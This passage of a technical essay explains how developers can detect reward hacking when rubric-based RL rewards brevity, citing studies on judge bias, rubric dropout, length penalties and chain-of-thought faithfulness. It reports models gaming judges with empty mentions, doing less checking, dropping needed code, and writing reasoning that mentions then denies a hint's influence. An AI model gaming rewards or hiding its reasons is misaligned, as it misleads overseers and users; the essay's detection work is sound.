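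With a rubric, a developer could similarly give the length bonus only to answers above a minimum quality score. If the score includes credit for avoiding faults, that minimum has to be higher than a blank answer's score. In the running example, a blank answer would still get the length bonus if the minimum were 0.3.

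## How can developers tell deserved brevity from inflated scores?

Suppose a model's answers shrink from twelve sentences to six during training while its reward rises. The model may have dropped guesses and padding, or useful explanation that no criterion covers. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, so a developer needs other measurements, several of which require no training.

### Scoring answers that nobody wants

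The easiest test is to add an empty answer and a stock refusal, such as "I can't advise on this, please see a doctor", to a group of answers that the model has written. The developer should then apply every term of the reward in the order the training code uses and compute the advantages. If the empty answer's advantage is positive, training would reinforce an empty answer whenever the model produced one. The raw scores mean little, because GRPO cancels any credit that every answer to a prompt receives.

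The share of prompts on which this happens is more useful than an average, since the problem is likely to start on hard prompts, where real answers lose more points than they earn. Scoring the refusal separately is also useful, because it can score higher than the blank page. On the burn rubric, a lenient judge that accepts "please see a doctor" as an explanation of which burns need a doctor would give the refusal 0.5 and the blank page 0.3.

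No published study of rubric rewards seems to report this test. The test would have exposed the bias towards refusals in KnowRL's reward before training. A bad result is a warning, but it doesn't mean the model will learn to give blank answers, because training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes.

### Cutting answers and rescoring them

A developer can also cut good answers down to their first one, three or six sentences and score each version. Under per-length scoring, the score will often rise as the answer gets shorter. A flat score is also a bad sign, because it means the judge isn't penalizing missing content. The test needs a control, since judges' scores also change when an answer is merely reworded.

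The closest published experiment is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how each reward changed. One reward was the usual weighted sum. Another grouped the same criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows the changes in points out of 100.

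| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice changed the reward about as much as rewording the answer. Adding an empty mention raised the reward eight times as much as the deletion lowered it. This agrees with Fan and Yoon's deletion test, in which judges often kept giving credit for content that was no longer there. The weighted sum encourages longer answers because mentions raise the reward, but a length penalty could easily reverse that incentive. Deleting the key advice lowers the reward so little that even a small bonus for brevity would outweigh the loss.

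Grouping criteria also affects how much credit a response gets for what it leaves out. Suppose the burn rubric puts "does not recommend butter" in the same group as the running water criterion. A blank response then fails that group and scores 0. If the butter criterion has its own group, the blank response scores 0.3.

When shortening an answer raises its reward, someone still has to decide whether the shorter version is better. A doctor, or a judge who sees both versions but not the rubric, can compare them. If the shorter version gets the higher reward but the reader prefers the full one, the reward is inflated.

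### Points per sentence

Developers can see where a rise in reward comes from by logging points earned and points lost separately. In this invented example, the model's answers shrink from 12 sentences to 6.

| | Points earned | Points lost | Net | Lost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| After training, same fault rate | 10 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| After training, lower fault rate | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.1 |

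In the middle row, the model makes as many mistakes per sentence as before. Its reward rose only because it wrote fewer sentences, and its answers lost two points of content as a result. In the last row, the remaining sentences are also more reliable, which benefits readers.

The middle row shows the developer which sentences to examine. It isn't necessarily a failure, since the missing sentences may have done more harm than good. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiments with questions about a document, most of the claims that MiMo-7B dropped were true.

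The log should sort criteria by whether they ask for content or for its absence, not by the sign of their weight.

### Reward against length within a group

A plot of reward against length shows whether training favors shorter or longer answers, but only if it compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt asks about a dose and gets answers of 3 and 5 sentences, which score 0.6 and 0.5. Another asks for a care plan and gets answers of 12 and 14 sentences, which score 0.9 and 0.8. Across all four answers, length and reward have a correlation of +0.86, but the shorter answer to each prompt scores higher, and GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. Before plotting, the developer should therefore subtract the mean length and mean reward of all answers to the same prompt from each answer's length and reward.

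The slope doesn't show whether the pressure is justified, and output length can also change for reasons other than a judge's preference about length. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added biases to a judge, none of which concerned length. Some automated detectors still diagnosed "length inflation" in runs where the judge favoured particular words or phrases.

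### Comparing answers of similar length

If a model's answers have changed in both length and quality, the developer can hold length roughly constant and see whether the difference in quality remains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for Qwen3-4B, whose answers had grown longer with training on medical rubrics. The researchers measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, and appropriateness is the score on general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Neither set of criteria was part of the training rubrics.

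| Training | Characters per answer | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the token limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| One overall rating | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the token limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The paper concludes that the loss comes from the weighted sum, not length, since the sum lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. The overall rating gained more than ten points with answers of almost the same length as the weighted sum's, which supports this conclusion.

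That conclusion is too broad. Even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment only rules out a large effect of length between about 7,000 and 12,000 characters. Training with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model produced answers of 4,100 characters and recovered most of the lost appropriateness. The paper attributes this recovery to the model having almost stopped learning, which is plausible given its small gain in coverage, but the data don't show whether that or the shorter length was responsible. One of the physicians' criteria for a baby with a fever also requires that the referral not be buried in a verbose answer, so some of the measured loss is about length by definition.

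The paper also regenerated answers from the weighted-sum and ProRubric models with the same 2,048-token limit. A judge without the rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of the decided medical comparisons and 79% of the scientific ones. Answers under the same limit can still differ in length, so this is a weaker control than pairing answers with about the same number of words.

If a model's answers have become shorter during training, the developer can compare them with the untrained model's answers of the same length, such as six sentences, to the same prompts. If the trained model's answers are better, it has learnt to write better short answers. If they are equally good, it may only have learnt to write short answers more often. In that case, the developer still has to find out whether readers prefer them to the old long ones.

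### A stronger judge with the same rubric

Developers can use a second judge to check whether the training judge's marks are still accurate. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it was affordable for occasional checks but not for training.

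Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores both rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

The researchers treat it as the sign of reward hacking when one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. The size of the gap between the scores is weak evidence, because one judge may be stricter than the other. If GPT-4o-mini were always 30 points too generous, its curve would be 30 points higher but have the same shape, so a constant bias can't explain why the curves move in opposite directions.

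That reasoning fails if a judge's bias depends on the answers, as Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Answer length is an obvious possible source of such bias. In translation experiments by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, judges gave longer passages lower scores although the quality hadn't changed. If quality stayed the same, a checking judge with this flaw would still lower its scores as answers grew, and a training judge with it would raise its scores as answers shrank. Measuring the gap separately for short, medium and long answers would help to detect this.

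The researchers compared the two judges criterion by criterion at step 600. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the criteria and Claude accepted 48.7%. Only GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the criteria, and only Claude accepted 2.5%, so almost all the errors favoured the model being trained. The comparison covered only criteria with positive weights. For a rubric with negative criteria, a developer would also need to count false alarms, which tend to penalize long answers, and missed faults, which tend to favour them.

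Rubric dropout, the paper's remedy, ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. With about half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% on medicine, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science, compared with 50.4%. These results come from one run per setting and don't show an effect on length. But late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit. A plot of reward against length within groups couldn't have revealed a relationship then, because the lengths no longer varied.

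When training drops criteria at random, all the answers in a group lose the same ones, so GRPO still cancels the credit they get for lacking faults. But a small rubric can lose all its positive criteria. If it has three positive and three negative criteria and training drops three, only the negative ones remain in one draw out of 20 on average, and a blank answer then gets the top score.

### A judge without the rubric

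Even a perfect judge can't detect a loss that the rubric doesn't cover. Showing a judge only the question and two answers can reveal such losses, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but the result depends heavily on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judges to compare the untrained model with the models trained on a weighted sum. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only decisions that were the same both times. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

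| Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the trained model's answers, which were more complete but far more repetitive. When the researchers asked DeepSeek about repetition separately, at most 1% of the trained answers it preferred passed that check. DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the extra content than to the length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't. A developer who had used only one of these judges would not have seen the disagreement and might have trusted the wrong result.

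It is safer to use several judges from a different model family than the training judge, and to ask about completeness, accuracy and repetition separately. On the medical answers, appropriateness scores fell by 28.1 points after training with the weighted sum when DeepSeek was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge was related to the training judge. Developers should also check the judges against human ratings. The researchers tested DeepSeek against physicians' marks on HealthBench, where its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

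### What else changes when brevity pays

All these tests examine the kind of answer that the model was trained to give. A reward for brevity can also change behaviour on other tasks. The best evidence comes from a reward that Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, designed for mathematics:

reward = c · (1 − α · S(z))

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in Dai and colleagues' reward, z is how many standard deviations the answer's length is above the average for right answers, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, and one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89.

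Arora and Zanette left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because accuracy dropped sharply when they included it. Even without it, strong length penalties reduced accuracy. With α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers on MATH-500 shrank from 4,044 tokens to 2,824, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.1%. With α = 0.4, answers shrank to 1,719 tokens and accuracy fell to 83.3%.

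In 2026, two researchers used the same reward, also without the division, to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics and then looked for side effects. They saw no collapse, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. These results are encouraging, but most of the runs lasted only about 100 steps, which may be too few to reveal a collapse, since several of Lee and colleagues' runs still looked healthy at step 400. The researchers also report that they couldn't shorten the reasoning much further without damaging the model's abilities.

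Some of the side effects look like reduced effort. In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one. The original model was right 94% of the time, usually by going through the text word by word. After training with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. When prompted to work step by step, it checked each word again. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is probably real, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained without the length penalty, so other effects of the training could have contributed.

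On a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete code. The most heavily shortened version of Qwen3-4B often moved the function correctly and then stopped, leaving out the rest of the class. Performance recovered when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing. The model had skipped only text it would have copied unchanged, but the user would still have received broken code. A judge that read the model's reasoning couldn't predict the omission.

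The researchers also tested requests for help with fraud and deception. The model refused about as often as before, but more of its refusals were terse and fewer included an explanation. The reward had never involved refusals, so the brevity must have carried over from mathematics. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, however, a judge found no clear change in made-up facts, tone or the amount of information, though a sample that small would reveal only large changes.

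### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

A model under pressure to be brief may also leave out the real reasons for its answers. Researchers test this with multiple-choice questions that include a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the hint changes the model's answer, they call its written reasoning faithful if it reveals the hint's influence.

The two researchers found that faithfulness rose as the length penalty made models more concise. By their account, Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, mainly because the two studies defined faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. The later study had GPT-5.1-mini decide whether the model gave the hint as a reason for its answer. If a model writes that the professor favours B but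 that it must think for itself, and then chooses B, its reasoning passes the keyword test but fails the stricter one.

The researchers applied both definitions to the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. By the stricter definition, faithfulness increased with the penalty. By the keyword definition, they matched the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model, but only after trying different positions for the hint. The hint's position also strongly affected the rates. Both findings can therefore be correct. The stricter definition is closer to what someone monitoring a model needs, because a passing mention followed by a denial is misleading. But a drop in mentions is still a loss, because even a passing mention gives a monitor something to investigate.

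Short reasoning might be more faithful in general, in which case training would only have made the model produce it more often. To check, the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness rate at each length to calculate what its overall rate would be if its reasoning were as short as the trained model's. For the strongest penalty, the difference in length left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained. At the same length, the trained model's reasoning was more likely to include an acknowledgment that the model had used the hint, and the researchers couldn't establish why.
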